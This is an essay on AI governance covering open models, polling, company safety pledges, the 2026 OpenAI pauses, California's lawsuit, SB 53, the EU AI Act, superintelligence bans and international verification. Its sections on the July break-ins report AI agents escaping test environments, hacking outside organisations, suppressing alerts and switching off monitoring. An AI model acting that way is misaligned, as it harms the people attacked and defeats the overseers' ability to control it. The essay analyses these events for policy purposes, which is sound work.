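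The two largest routes also have conflicting implications for policy. A law that slowed only the democracies might help an autocracy overtake them. But a president who was free to make secret arrangements with a favoured company would find it easier to form an alliance with it. A statute could make this harder by requiring orders to be published and letting rival companies challenge them in court. A law designed to prevent seizures of power should therefore restrict private arrangements between officials and developers while delaying responsible developers as little as possible.

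### Open models as a check on power

Another way to prevent anyone from controlling AI is to give it to everybody. Jeremy Howard made this argument in 2023 in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*, replying to the proposal by Anderljung and colleagues for safety standards and licensing. His argument has four steps:

1. Nobody can guarantee that a general-purpose model is harmless, so a safety rule will in practice let the public use only a restricted service, such as a chatbot.
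2. People inside the company keep the full model, which they can retrain, study and use without restrictions. They can also use it to build the next model faster than anyone outside.
3. If AI becomes extremely powerful, this advantage could make the company stronger than any state. Ambitious people will then try to steal the model or take over the organisations that control it.
4. A licensing board would not solve the problem, because the unelected people who decided who could build such models might become the most powerful group in the world.

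Howard also thought that limits on training would require intolerable surveillance, since thousands of people could combine their gaming computers to train a model. He preferred to regulate how people use AI. For example, anyone connecting it to sensitive infrastructure would have to disclose this and sometimes pass a safety check. Most people are not malicious, so he expected that giving everyone the full models would help defenders more than attackers.

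Published weights are a check on both companies and governments, because no order like the one that took Fable 5 offline could recall them. But they also couldn't be recalled if the model turned out to help people make pathogens, and having mostly well-meaning users offers little protection if one malicious user can start a pandemic.

Open models also distribute power less evenly than Howard hoped, because a model is of limited use without the chips to run it. A student and a large company may have the same weights, but the company can run thousands of copies at once. Regulating only use also doesn't cover everything that can go wrong. The break-ins of summer 2026 happened during testing, although Howard argued that developing a model cannot be harmful because a model does nothing until someone uses it. Testing is a kind of use, but a rule that applied only once a customer connected the model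 to something important would have come too late.

### Whom does each arrangement leave unchecked?

| Arrangement | Who decides | What can restrain them | Who remains largely unchecked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company self-governance | Executives and directors | Investors, customers, staff who resign, lawsuits after harm | Company leaders who agree with one another |
| Executive discretion without a statute | The president and officials | Elections, congressional hearings, lawsuits under other laws | Officials who act in secret |
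| A regulator bound by courts and a legislature | Appointed officials, within limits set by law | Judges, budgets, public reporting, repeal | A regulator that fails to act, or a government that ignores the courts |
| Court-ordered halts | A judge, when the government applies | Appeals and rules of evidence | A developer whom the government chooses not to challenge |
| Widely released open models | Anyone with the weights and enough chips | Criminal law, usually after harm | Malicious or careless users |

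Giving control to a regulator bound by courts and a legislature leaves the fewest people with unchecked power, at least where officials obey court orders. The main weakness of this option is that the regulator might not act. For example, if the president appoints the regulator and favours one company, the regulator might never use its powers against that company.

Requiring a judge's approval before every halt protects companies from political attacks but does nothing about this weakness, because a judge cannot open a case. Congress could reduce the problem by letting someone else, such as a state attorney general or an independent inspector, open one.

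Congress can also use some of its existing powers while it debates a statute. 80,000 Hours suggests making company staff testify under oath about which models their companies are training, how much computing power they are using and whether they have hidden embarrassing safety results. Hearings would make companies and the officials who deal with them easier to hold to account, though they cannot stop a model.

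### What do polls show about public consent?

Most Americans appear to want AI safety rules. After the November elections, 80,000 Hours reported that four in five Americans, including almost 80% of Republicans, want the government to keep such rules even if they slow development. It also reported that 67% think AI is advancing too quickly and 2% too slowly. It gives no question wording, sample or date for either figure, so the exact percentages may be unreliable. Ordinary sampling error can't explain the gap between 67% and 2%, but the wording of the question may have influenced the answers.

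Public support for "rules" is weak evidence of support for any particular law. Suppose 35% of people want only disclosure, 25% also want outside testing, 20% want licensing as well, and the remaining 20% want no rules at all. A poll would find 80% support for rules, although 55% of the public opposed mandatory testing and 80% opposed licensing. FRONTIER's supporters, MONITOR's supporters and a company that wanted Congress to require only a published safety plan could all cite that poll.

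The figure on speed is just as ambiguous. Someone who thinks AI is moving too fast may want companies to slow down voluntarily, or may want a statute or a treaty. They may also be worried about jobs rather than extinction. The elections do not settle the matter either, since 80,000 Hours ranks AI only fourth or fifth among the causes of the swing against the government.

A more useful poll would describe a specific power and its drawback. The pollster might ask whether the Secretary of Commerce should be able to suspend a model for 45 days, subject to a challenge in court, if this would delay some medical research. A random half of the sample could also be reminded that the president appoints the Secretary. If support were much lower in that half, it would suggest that people want AI companies restrained, but not by a presidential appointee.

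Opinion could also change quickly after a disaster. 80,000 Hours expects that a severe incident would bring in legislators who know less about AI, and that the public might come to see interference with AI companies as good in itself. It predicts the slogan "ban superintelligence". A law passed then would have strong support, but voters might not have considered how officials could use its emergency powers years later. An expiry date would require legislators to justify those powers again after the panic was over.

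## How have voluntary restraint and binding rules worked so far?

AI companies have kept some of their safety promises, and in 2026 OpenAI made a real sacrifice by slowing its own research. But it did so after its models had broken into another company's computers, and it decided for itself when to start again. California and the EU have used their new laws mainly to gather information. No penalty under either law was public by early December 2026.

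This record covers about three years of promises and less than one year of enforcement. It shows what companies published, paused and reported, but not whether any of those actions lowered the risk of extinction.

### Did companies keep their 2023 and 2024 promises?

In 2023 leading AI companies promised the White House that they would test their models, protect them against theft and report publicly on the models' capabilities. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) scored each company against a rubric, using public evidence of its conduct. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry safety body, took the top six places with at least 60% each. They are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon.

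A low score can mean that a company broke a commitment or that it kept the commitment without disclosing it. The study often could not determine which, because the commitments were vague and the White House had set up no way to monitor them. A high score does not show that the commitments changed a company's behavior, since OpenAI might have tested its models just as thoroughly without them.

The promises made in Seoul in 2024 are easier to check, because each company said it would publish a safety framework. By late 2025, the number of signatories had grown from sixteen to twenty. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) reported at that time that eight of the twenty, including all three Chinese signatories, had still not published a framework.

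*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded the twelve frameworks that existed, using criteria adapted from safety-critical industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic came first with 34%, Cohere came last with 8%, and the median was 18%. Low marks are perhaps natural in such a young field, but most companies could do much better without inventing anything, since a company that copied the best practice already in use at each of its competitors would have scored 54%, three times the median.

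The wording of the frameworks is a more serious problem than the scores. Stelling and colleagues found many commitments too vague for an outsider to predict what a company would do, or to tell afterwards whether it had kept its word. A company that keeps its promises can therefore do well in the first study but badly in the second because it promised so little. The state laws have the same weakness because they enforce these frameworks.

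### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, once contained one of the clearest promises in the industry. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, explains that earlier versions committed the company to pause if a model's abilities outran its safeguards.

Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed that promise. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that under the new policy Anthropic would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. For example, if Anthropic trained a model that could help someone make a biological weapon and its safeguards were not ready, the old policy required it to stop, but the new one would let it continue if a rival was close behind.

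Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) replaces the pledge with safety recommendations for the whole industry, a "Frontier Safety Roadmap" for the company, and risk reports with provision for external review. Anthropic (2026) said the new version would keep what had worked and make its decisions more transparent. Firstpost reported that the company also attributed dropping the pledge to "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

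*Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, by the blogger thezvi, reports that many people who follow Anthropic closely think it broke its word. Some of them now consider every laboratory's safety promises worthless, though companies have kept some promises that cost them money. Anthropic's explanation does support the argument that competition puts cautious companies at a disadvantage. A company known for taking safety seriously concluded that it would lose too much by stopping alone, and said that weak regulation was part of the reason.

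The change shows how easily a company can revise its own rules. Anthropic's changelog lists four further versions between April and July 2026. Some of those revisions may have made the policy stricter, but no one outside the company had to approve them. The change does not show that Anthropic became reckless. In November, nine months after giving up its duty to pause, it announced a pause on general releases of new advanced models.

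### OpenAI's pauses in August and September

After its agents attacked Hugging Face in July, OpenAI stopped running its most advanced models in research settings where they could execute code or reach the internet. It let individual projects resume once it had checked them. On 18 August it announced that it had also paused reinforcement-learning training for two weeks on models it intended to release. Its largest planned training run stayed on hold. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* quotes the company as saying it had "temporarily slowed the pace of scaling" to meet higher safety standards.

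According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), the new security requirements caused significant costs and delays. OpenAI estimated that its expanded monitoring added 20% to the computing power used to run the monitored models. It also expected staff to pause any activity that set off a serious alert unless they could establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. Meta was speeding up during the same period.

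In September a research model exploited a configuration error and gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI again paused the training of its most capable models. To test its repairs, it had teams of AI agents try to break out of their own restricted environments, and it fixed the previously unknown flaws they found. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings* quotes the company as saying it restarted training on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began.

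OpenAI did not describe the restart publicly until 23 October. The day before, METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI safety, had published the results of a pilot review from earlier in the year. The reviewers found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal system, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had since fixed every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

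The pauses are good evidence that companies sometimes put safety before speed. OpenAI gave up weeks of work on its most valuable products without a court or regulator ordering it to.

The pauses are weaker evidence that voluntary restraint can prevent a disaster. Each followed a containment failure, and together they lasted less than four weeks. That was enough time to repair software but probably not to learn why the models had behaved as they did. In early October, within days of the restart, OpenAI reported that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and switch monitoring off. The company had already decided, without needing any outsider's agreement, that training was safe to resume.

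### Who discovered the break-ins?

Hugging Face noticed the July attack, which involved hundreds of agents running on experimental OpenAI models and lasted about two and a half days. According to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, OpenAI says it learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it, days later. The complaint also alleges that in the preceding weeks OpenAI ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped the test environment.

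OpenAI's technical report on the incident dates the attack to 11–13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and OpenAI announced on 21 July that its own agents were responsible. The public waited eight days after the attack ended to learn whose AI had carried it out. The wait might have been much longer if the target had been less skilled at computer security.

Ten days after OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic said that its models had hacked three organisations during testing, according to KIRO 7's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking*. Anthropic's outside testing firm had set up the environment wrongly, so a model meant to work in a simulation had access to the real internet. The incidents went back to April, so the public learned of the earliest about three months after it happened. OpenAI's disclosure may have led Anthropic to check its records, though the timing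 alone does not prove it.

Other developers had similar problems. Meta said its systems had hacked into places they should not have entered. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's commissioner for digital technology, also named Google DeepMind and independent evaluators, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*. By late October OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

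In a lawsuit against OpenAI, California says the company told the state attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. KPBS's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports that this is more than the company had disclosed publicly or outside researchers had found. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) points out that OpenAI reported these cases itself and that they are not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. Some may have been minor.

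### Did any law require disclosure?

No American law written for frontier AI appears to have required OpenAI to report the Hugging Face attack. California officials said the attack did not meet the reporting threshold in SB 53, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). Legislators had narrowed the bill before it passed so that some kinds of incident counted only if they resulted in harm, according to a California State Assembly analysis. The law also sets a shorter, 24-hour deadline for incidents that pose an imminent risk of death or serious injury, but that provision does not appear to have required a report either.

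The Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, opposed SB 53 because it would make developers prepare for "hypothetical risks" instead of demonstrable harms. The Los Angeles Times' *Newsom signs AI transparency bill prioritizing safety* (2025) quoted the objection on the day the governor signed the bill. Less than ten months later, one of those risks had become real, but the law's reporting requirement did not cover that kind of harm.

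Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 1047 and SB 53, said the governor should have signed SB 1047, the stronger bill. In August, OpenAI asked California to broaden SB 53 to cover incidents during training and evaluation (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*).

OpenAI voluntarily disclosed a great deal, publishing technical reports and letting independent organisations publish theirs. But the attorney general, who had subpoenaed the company in October, obtained a count that the public reports did not contain. This is the best evidence so far that investigators with legal powers learn things that voluntary disclosure leaves out, although it is a single case and rests on the state's account of what OpenAI told it.

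### What have the binding rules produced?

| | California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | EU AI Act, enforceable against model developers since August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Filings | Public frameworks and release reports; confidential summaries of internal risks | Documents for regulators; no full account is public |
| Incident reports | No official figures until 2027 | No figures public |
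| Information requests | None public under this law | Formal requests on safety and copyright; later questions about the break-ins |
| Alleged breaches | One public allegation, by a watchdog group | Possible failures at OpenAI and Anthropic under examination |
| Penalties | None public | None |

#### California

Nobody outside the California government yet knows how many incident reports, if any, its Office of Emergency Services has received. The office will publish its first annual summary in 2027, which will combine the reports and make them anonymous. The summaries of internal risk assessments are confidential because legislators removed a requirement to publish them. There is therefore no public evidence of whether California learned much in the law's first year.

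The first public allegation of a breach came in February, when the Midas Project, a watchdog group, said OpenAI had released its GPT-5.3-Codex model without safeguards that the company's framework required. The model had reached the framework's "high" level of cybersecurity risk, and those safeguards were meant to stop a model from deceiving people or sabotaging safety research. OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework and that the safeguards were necessary only in narrower circumstances, but it conceded that the wording was "ambiguous" (Fortune, 2026).

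No official finding on the allegation is public. The dispute illustrates an earlier warning by Stelling and colleagues that a regulator has little to enforce when a developer writes an unclear rule and then explains what it meant.

California has acted more forcefully under older law. On 16 November Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI for unfair competition and public nuisance. The California Attorney General's *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) says the company misled and endangered the public by testing advanced models without adequate safeguards. According to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), OpenAI answered that the suit seemed to single it out over a problem every major laboratory had identified, and listed the reports and new safeguards it had produced since July. No court has ruled on the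 claims.

The suit seeks $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If a court counted each of the 80 losses of control as one violation by each of the two defendants, the total would be $400,000, a negligible sum for OpenAI. A court could count far more violations, for example if it found that OpenAI had misled many people. The request for an injunction matters more because a judge could order the company to change how it tests its models.

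The case gives some support to those who think existing law is enough, because a general statute covered conduct that the specialised one had missed. But Bonta filed it four months after the attack, and a ruling could take years. Fifteen states have also demanded more openness from OpenAI, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, though such a demand does not by itself compel an answer.

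SB 53 can also be judged by a more modest aim. In *Trust but Verify*, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) describe it as a way to gather evidence for later laws while officials are still unsure what to require. They call it a critical first step, but think California still needs to ensure that enough serious incidents are reported, build its capacity to evaluate models and prepare for recursive self-improvement. If the law's central job is to gather evidence, it failed at that job by missing the Hugging Face attack.

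#### The European Union

The European Commission gained its enforcement powers over developers of general-purpose models on 2 August, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). Its AI Office, which enforces the rules, was adding 38 staff. On 29 August the office sent its first formal requests for information. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports that one set asked developers about safety, security and outside evaluation. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data, a duty that had applied to new models for a year. Those companies evidently did not treat the duty as urgent while nobody could enforce it.

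In October the AI Office asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many break-ins there had been over the summer, whether they had affected European organisations, and how the companies had changed their risk assessments. It received the answers on 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages* (2026). In early December Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings that month or in January. A spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had requested information and was assessing the replies.

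The outcome may depend on whether the Act covers a model still in testing. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that some lawyers say it does not. A Commission official told journalists that the rules would not be applied during testing, but would apply once a model got out and affected the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. On that reading, the Commission could punish a developer after containment failed but might have little power to inspect the containment beforehand. Others argue that the Act's duty to assess and reduce risks extends to a model's development.

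The EU has moved quickly for a regulator, but more slowly than AI development. If it opens proceedings in January, six months will have passed since the attack. OpenAI stopped and restarted training twice in less than three months.

### British banks before 2008

Banking has a longer record of light-touch supervision. From 2001 the Financial Services Authority (FSA) supervised British banks under a statute that imposed binding duties, backed by penalties, but the government wanted it to enforce them gently. In 2005 Gordon Brown, then the finance minister, promised business leaders "not just a light touch but a limited touch".

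After the financial crisis, the FSA's new chairman, Adair Turner, examined what had gone wrong. The *Turner Review* (2009) found that supervisors had assumed markets mostly correct themselves and that a bank's senior managers were best placed to manage its risks. They had therefore concentrated on whether a bank had proper systems and procedures, and had seldom challenged its strategy.

Northern Rock, a mortgage lender, shows why this mattered. It funded long-term loans largely with short-term borrowing on financial markets. When those markets froze in August 2007, it could not renew its borrowing, and in September its customers queued to withdraw their savings. The government nationalised it five months later. A supervisor who checked only its procedures could have missed the danger in its strategy. The auditors required by the White House Accord have a similarly limited job.

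The comparison has limits. American supervisors kept examiners permanently inside the largest banks, yet Washington Mutual collapsed and Citigroup needed a rescue. Stricter supervision might not have saved the British banks either, because international rules let banks everywhere operate with too little capital. Governments were also able to lend to failing banks, nationalise them and write better rules afterwards, but they could do none of this after an AI system had permanently escaped human control.

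### US nuclear licensing

Opponents of licensing often cite nuclear power, which they say American safety regulation stifled. Utilities later cancelled every reactor they ordered between 1974 and 1978, and ordered almost no more for the next three decades. Critics blame rules that changed during construction, and the principle that exposure to radiation should be "as low as reasonably achievable". The principle doesn't define when a plant is safe enough, so a regulator can demand more protection whenever the owner can afford it.

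Losing those plants probably caused deaths, because utilities burned coal instead. Pushker Kharecha and James Hansen, then at NASA, estimated in 2013 that nuclear power had prevented about 1.84 million deaths from air pollution worldwide between 1971 and 2009.

But regulation was only one cause of the decline. Demand for electricity grew more slowly after the 1973 oil crisis, and high interest rates made large projects harder to finance. *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction* (Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues, 2020) found that factors outside the standard reactor hardware, such as supervising workers, accounted for more than half of the rise in costs between 1976 and 1987. The cost of the building that contains a reactor more than doubled between 1976 and 2017, and safety rules explained only part of the increase.

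The benefits of regulation are also hard to measure. No member of the public is known to have died of radiation from an accident at a commercial American nuclear plant. Strict licensing may be the reason, or lighter rules might have been enough.

The largest difference between nuclear power and AI is that a reactor accident can devastate a region but cannot kill everyone, whereas AI might. Suppose a licensing law for AI led to as many deaths as Kharecha and Hansen estimate nuclear power has prevented. Counting only the eight billion people alive today, the law would still save lives on balance if it cut the chance of extinction by more than about 1 in 4,300. If it delayed useful models without reducing that chance, it would repeat the worst effects of nuclear regulation without the same justification.

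## Would a ban or an international agreement be better than either?

Some critics think both a light touch and ordinary regulation would fail against superintelligence. A light touch lets companies decide whether to build it, and most of the proposed statutes would let a company go ahead once its model had passed a test. Supporters of a ban say no existing test is good enough. Others would slow all developers together, or seek an international agreement so that no country gains by ignoring the limits.

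### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Senator Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, introduced this bill in September 2026 as S. 5493 and H.R. 10538. It would permanently ban superintelligence and temporarily stop work on advanced AI.

The pause would cover systems that took at least 10^25 operations to train, the threshold at which the EU presumes systemic risk. While it lasted, nobody could train, modify or fine-tune such a system, or deploy an unreleased one, according to the Hong Kong newspaper The Standard. The pause would start at once and end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules (Stan, 2026, *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*). Companies would then need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI.

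Under Sanders and Casar's bill to ban artificial superintelligence, people who recklessly broke certain provisions could go to prison for up to 20 years. In *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar compare this to the penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons and say that companies would face a "corporate death penalty". Casar told reporters that the bill also targets recursive self-improvement, according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*.

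The pause has two practical problems. Its ban on modifying covered systems, read literally, would stop a developer from retraining a released model to fix a dangerous flaw. The president could also prolong the pause by leaving posts in the department vacant, or shorten it by filling them quickly and approving weak rules.

Some employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind endorsed the bill, but it was unlikely to pass in a Republican Congress, according to ABC News' *Sen. Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence, create Dept. of AI* (2026). Its sponsors will have to reintroduce it in January. Representative Yassamin Ansari, an Arizona Democrat, wants her party to make the pause and the ban its top priorities once it controls both chambers. President Trump would probably veto them. "We will only encourage superintelligence," he told the United Nations in September, though he seems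 to use "superintelligence" to mean AI in general.

### The British bill

Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, introduced the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, which the campaign group ControlAI drafted, on 8 September. The bill would ban the development, deployment and operation of superintelligence in the UK. It would also have the government restrict "precursors", which Mondaq describes as resources or inputs that could materially contribute to building superintelligence. The bill also calls on Britain to seek an international ban.

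More than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support the bill, according to *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026). The government said the bill was not the right approach. It was still considering narrower measures against national-security risks, according to *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026).

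The bill was due for its second reading, the first full debate on a bill, on 13 November. That debate probably did not happen. Five days later, *Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI* (Davies, 2026) described the Plaid Cymru MP's upcoming debate as the first of its kind. Parliament gives backbenchers' bills little time, and very few become law (Pinsent Masons, *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*).

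### Would GPT-6 Astra count as superintelligence?

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, the day Sanders announced his plan. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that Greg Brockman said the model could be powerful enough to qualify as artificial general intelligence, which usually means AI that can do most mental work about as well as people. The table compares the model with five definitions, including one from a separate British proposal for an emergency "kill switch", described in ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment*.

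| Definition | What the system must be able to do | Does Astra qualify? |
|---|---|---|
| US summary, 3 September | Match or exceed people across a broad range of tasks, or be easy to modify so that it can | Probably, if Brockman is right |
| US bill, first test | Exceed people across most domains | Depends on which people |
| US bill, second test | Destroy or disempower humanity, including by overthrowing the federal government | No sign of it |
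| UK bill | Seriously damage UK security by overcoming or bypassing human authorities | Arguable |
| UK kill-switch amendment | Compromise national security, escape oversight and upend international stability, all without human direction | Probably not |

Sanders and Casar narrowed their definition in the three weeks before they introduced the bill. The first version would have permanently banned AI that was as good as people. The later version covers only AI that is better than people, but the published summaries do not specify which people. Astra, for example, might know more than an average adult about most academic subjects and still do worse than a leading specialist on a project lasting several weeks. American courts tend to read unclear criminal laws in the defendant's favour, so a vague definition could weaken the ban.

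The second American test describes the danger more directly, but nobody can safely check whether a system could overthrow a government, so a developer could honestly say it did not know.

The British bill covers a system that can "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" the relevant authorities, if that ability could seriously damage the country's security. The system does not have to be more intelligent than people, so a model that was excellent at hacking and mediocre at everything else might qualify. In late November a cyberattack forced the Department for Work and Pensions to take some services offline, and Burnham said AI tools had enabled the attack. A model that could do the same to the Ministry of Defence would come close to meeting the bill's definition, even if a person was directing it.

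All five definitions describe what a system can do, which a developer may learn only after building it. A ban on development has to apply before the system is built, so its effect would depend mostly on the American compute threshold and the British controls on precursors.

### The case for prohibition

Supporters of a ban argue that superintelligence could permanently disempower people and that no existing test can show in advance whether a system would do so. A regulator that approved such a system by mistake might be unable to correct the error.

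The AI Security Institute, the British government's testing body, supports the claim about testing. According to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, Burnham cited a letter on 30 November in which the institute said there was "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for "substantially more capable systems". The institute did not conclude that governments should ban such systems.

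Suppose 10 in every 100 designs for a superintelligence would kill everyone, and a regulator's test catches half of these. The regulator would approve 90 safe designs and 5 fatal ones, so about 1 in 19 approved systems would cause extinction. To reduce that to 1 in 10,000, the test could miss no more than about 1 in 1,100 of the fatal designs. To be 95% confident that the test was this accurate, the regulator would have to try it on about 3,300 dangerous systems without a single miss, and nobody could safely build those systems.

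If these assumptions are roughly right, an honest licensing authority would have to refuse every application to build superintelligence, which would amount to a ban. But an authority under pressure might accept a weak test, whereas lifting a statutory ban would require a vote in Congress. Someone who thinks only one design in a million is dangerous would not need such a demanding test, so the case for a ban depends on believing that the danger is fairly likely.

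The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders also says Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic took no meaningful steps to keep their promises to stop or delay development if their technology outpaced their safeguards. That is too harsh on OpenAI, which had paused some of its training in August.

### Four objections to a ban

The first objection is that the American bill covers far more than superintelligence. Outside estimates put the training compute of GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, at about twice the bill's threshold. The pause would stop work on models no more capable than ones the public has used for years. A hospital that wanted to fine-tune one of them on its own records would also have to wait. A higher threshold would exempt more ordinary uses but would also miss dangerous models trained with less compute. The bill lets the head of the new department adjust the threshold every year, so this problem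 is easier to fix than the vague definition.

A ban would also give up the benefits of superintelligence. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, an OpenAI safety researcher who supports the bill, thinks superintelligence could go "extremely right or extremely wrong". Supporters can answer that many benefits don't require it, since a program that designs drugs doesn't have to outperform people at law or military planning. Congress could also repeal the ban if researchers learned to build superintelligence safely. But repeal can take many years, and people could die because of the delay.

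The third objection is that other countries could still build it. The British government used this argument against the kill switch, saying that blocking access in Britain would not prevent people elsewhere from developing or misusing AI. The objection is strong against a ban in Britain alone, because most frontier training happens in other countries. Sobel's bill would matter mainly as a step towards an international agreement. An American ban would stop most of the leading developers, but rivals abroad could catch up.

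Finally, the threat of prison might lead researchers to work in secret. Companies now publish safety reports and let some outsiders test their models, but a criminal project would do neither. Research that remained legal could also make a later breakthrough easier. If better methods cut the computation needed for a given capability by two-thirds every year, a system that takes 10^27 operations to train today would take fewer than 10^25 in a little over four years. A large secret project would still need thousands of chips and many skilled staff, any of whom could report it. But smaller projects would become practical as training required less computation, so the ban would get harder to enforce the longer it lasted.

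### Slowing everyone down together

Dario Amodei proposed a middle course in his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. According to Mondaq, he called for outside evaluators to work inside AI companies, common international safety standards, and limits on the rate of unchecked AI progress. In a November sequel, he also called for legislation to manage that pace, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*.

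If every developer slowed by the same amount, none would fall behind by being cautious, but they would first have to agree on what to limit. Suppose each would otherwise double the computing power in its largest training run every six months, and an agreement allows one doubling a year. The largest runs would reach 64 times today's size in six years instead of three, which would give safety researchers three more years to prepare. But after one year, a company that secretly kept to the old pace would be using twice as much computing power as its rivals, a lead equal to a full year of permitted growth. Inspectors would therefore have to catch cheating within months.

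A limit on computing power would not be enough if AI systems were discovering better training methods by themselves. The agreement would also have to cover how developers use new models in research, perhaps through a compulsory wait like the one Amodei has suggested.

American companies would take a legal risk by making such a deal among themselves, because antitrust law generally forbids competitors from agreeing to restrict what they produce. Congress could exempt the agreement or have a regulator set the pace, as the draft SAFE AI Act would.

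Pacing keeps more of AI's benefits than a ban and gives researchers less reason to work in secret. But it reduces the danger only if people use the extra time to learn how to control more capable systems. If they don't, the same dangerous system arrives three years later. A pacing agreement must therefore specify a point at which development stops until people know how to control the next systems, such as the capability thresholds that Altman and Brockman propose.

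### Burnham's Manchester Compact

On 30 November Burnham told a parliamentary committee that AI was approaching a tipping point because recursive self-improvement might be near. The AI Security Institute wrote in its letter that this prospect had "come a lot closer in recent months". The institute believed, though it was "highly uncertain", that AI could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control it.

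Burnham called on countries to adopt the principle that "humans must always retain control over AI systems", according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*. He proposed four guardrails:

- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about risks and quick to report incidents.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
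- AI benefits the public and stays out of the hands of people who would misuse it.

He wants the G20, a group of the world's largest economies, to agree to these in a "Manchester Compact" at its summit there on 27–28 November 2027. The AI Security Institute is to publish proposed technical standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami. Burnham acknowledged that the world could not wait until late 2027 to act.

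The principle is much stricter than most of the guardrails. Openness, incident reports and independent checks resemble the disclosure and verification duties in American bills, and none of them limits capability. But if the institute is right that nobody can show today's safety techniques would work on much more capable systems, a government that took the principle literally would have to forbid those systems for now. Burnham's government has rejected a bill that would forbid them.

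The G20 works by consensus, so either the United States or China could block the compact. Trump wrote in September that the only guardrail AI needs is a "strong and smart" president, according to the Associated Press's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). China's language is closer to Burnham's. President Xi Jinping has spoken of AI that will "always remain under human control", according to Stanisland Magazine's *AI Bill* (2026). But "human control" could mean control by a ruling party. China's foreign ministry also responded to Amodei's September essay by criticising "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition".

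### Talks between the United States and China

After a summit in September, the two governments agreed to hold a dialogue on AI and set up a channel for discussing incidents. The channel could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. If an escaped American model attacked a Chinese power grid, for example, American officials could explain that nobody had ordered the attack and share what they knew about stopping it. This would work only if the government reporting the incident admitted an embarrassing failure quickly and the other government believed it.

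In November 2024 Presidents Xi and Biden affirmed that people, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. This was easy to agree on because neither country gave up a capability it wanted, and the statement included no inspections. An agreement to limit frontier training would require both countries to give up something valuable and prove that they had.

### Could inspectors verify a treaty?

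Most proposals for verifying a treaty start with the chips that train AI, because few companies can make the most advanced ones. Inspectors would record each chip as it left the factory, then visit data centres to confirm that the registered chips were there. They could check how the chips were being used by examining records of training runs and repeating small parts of the calculations to see whether the results matched. Chipmakers could also add hardware that reported a chip's location or prevented large groups of chips from training a model together.

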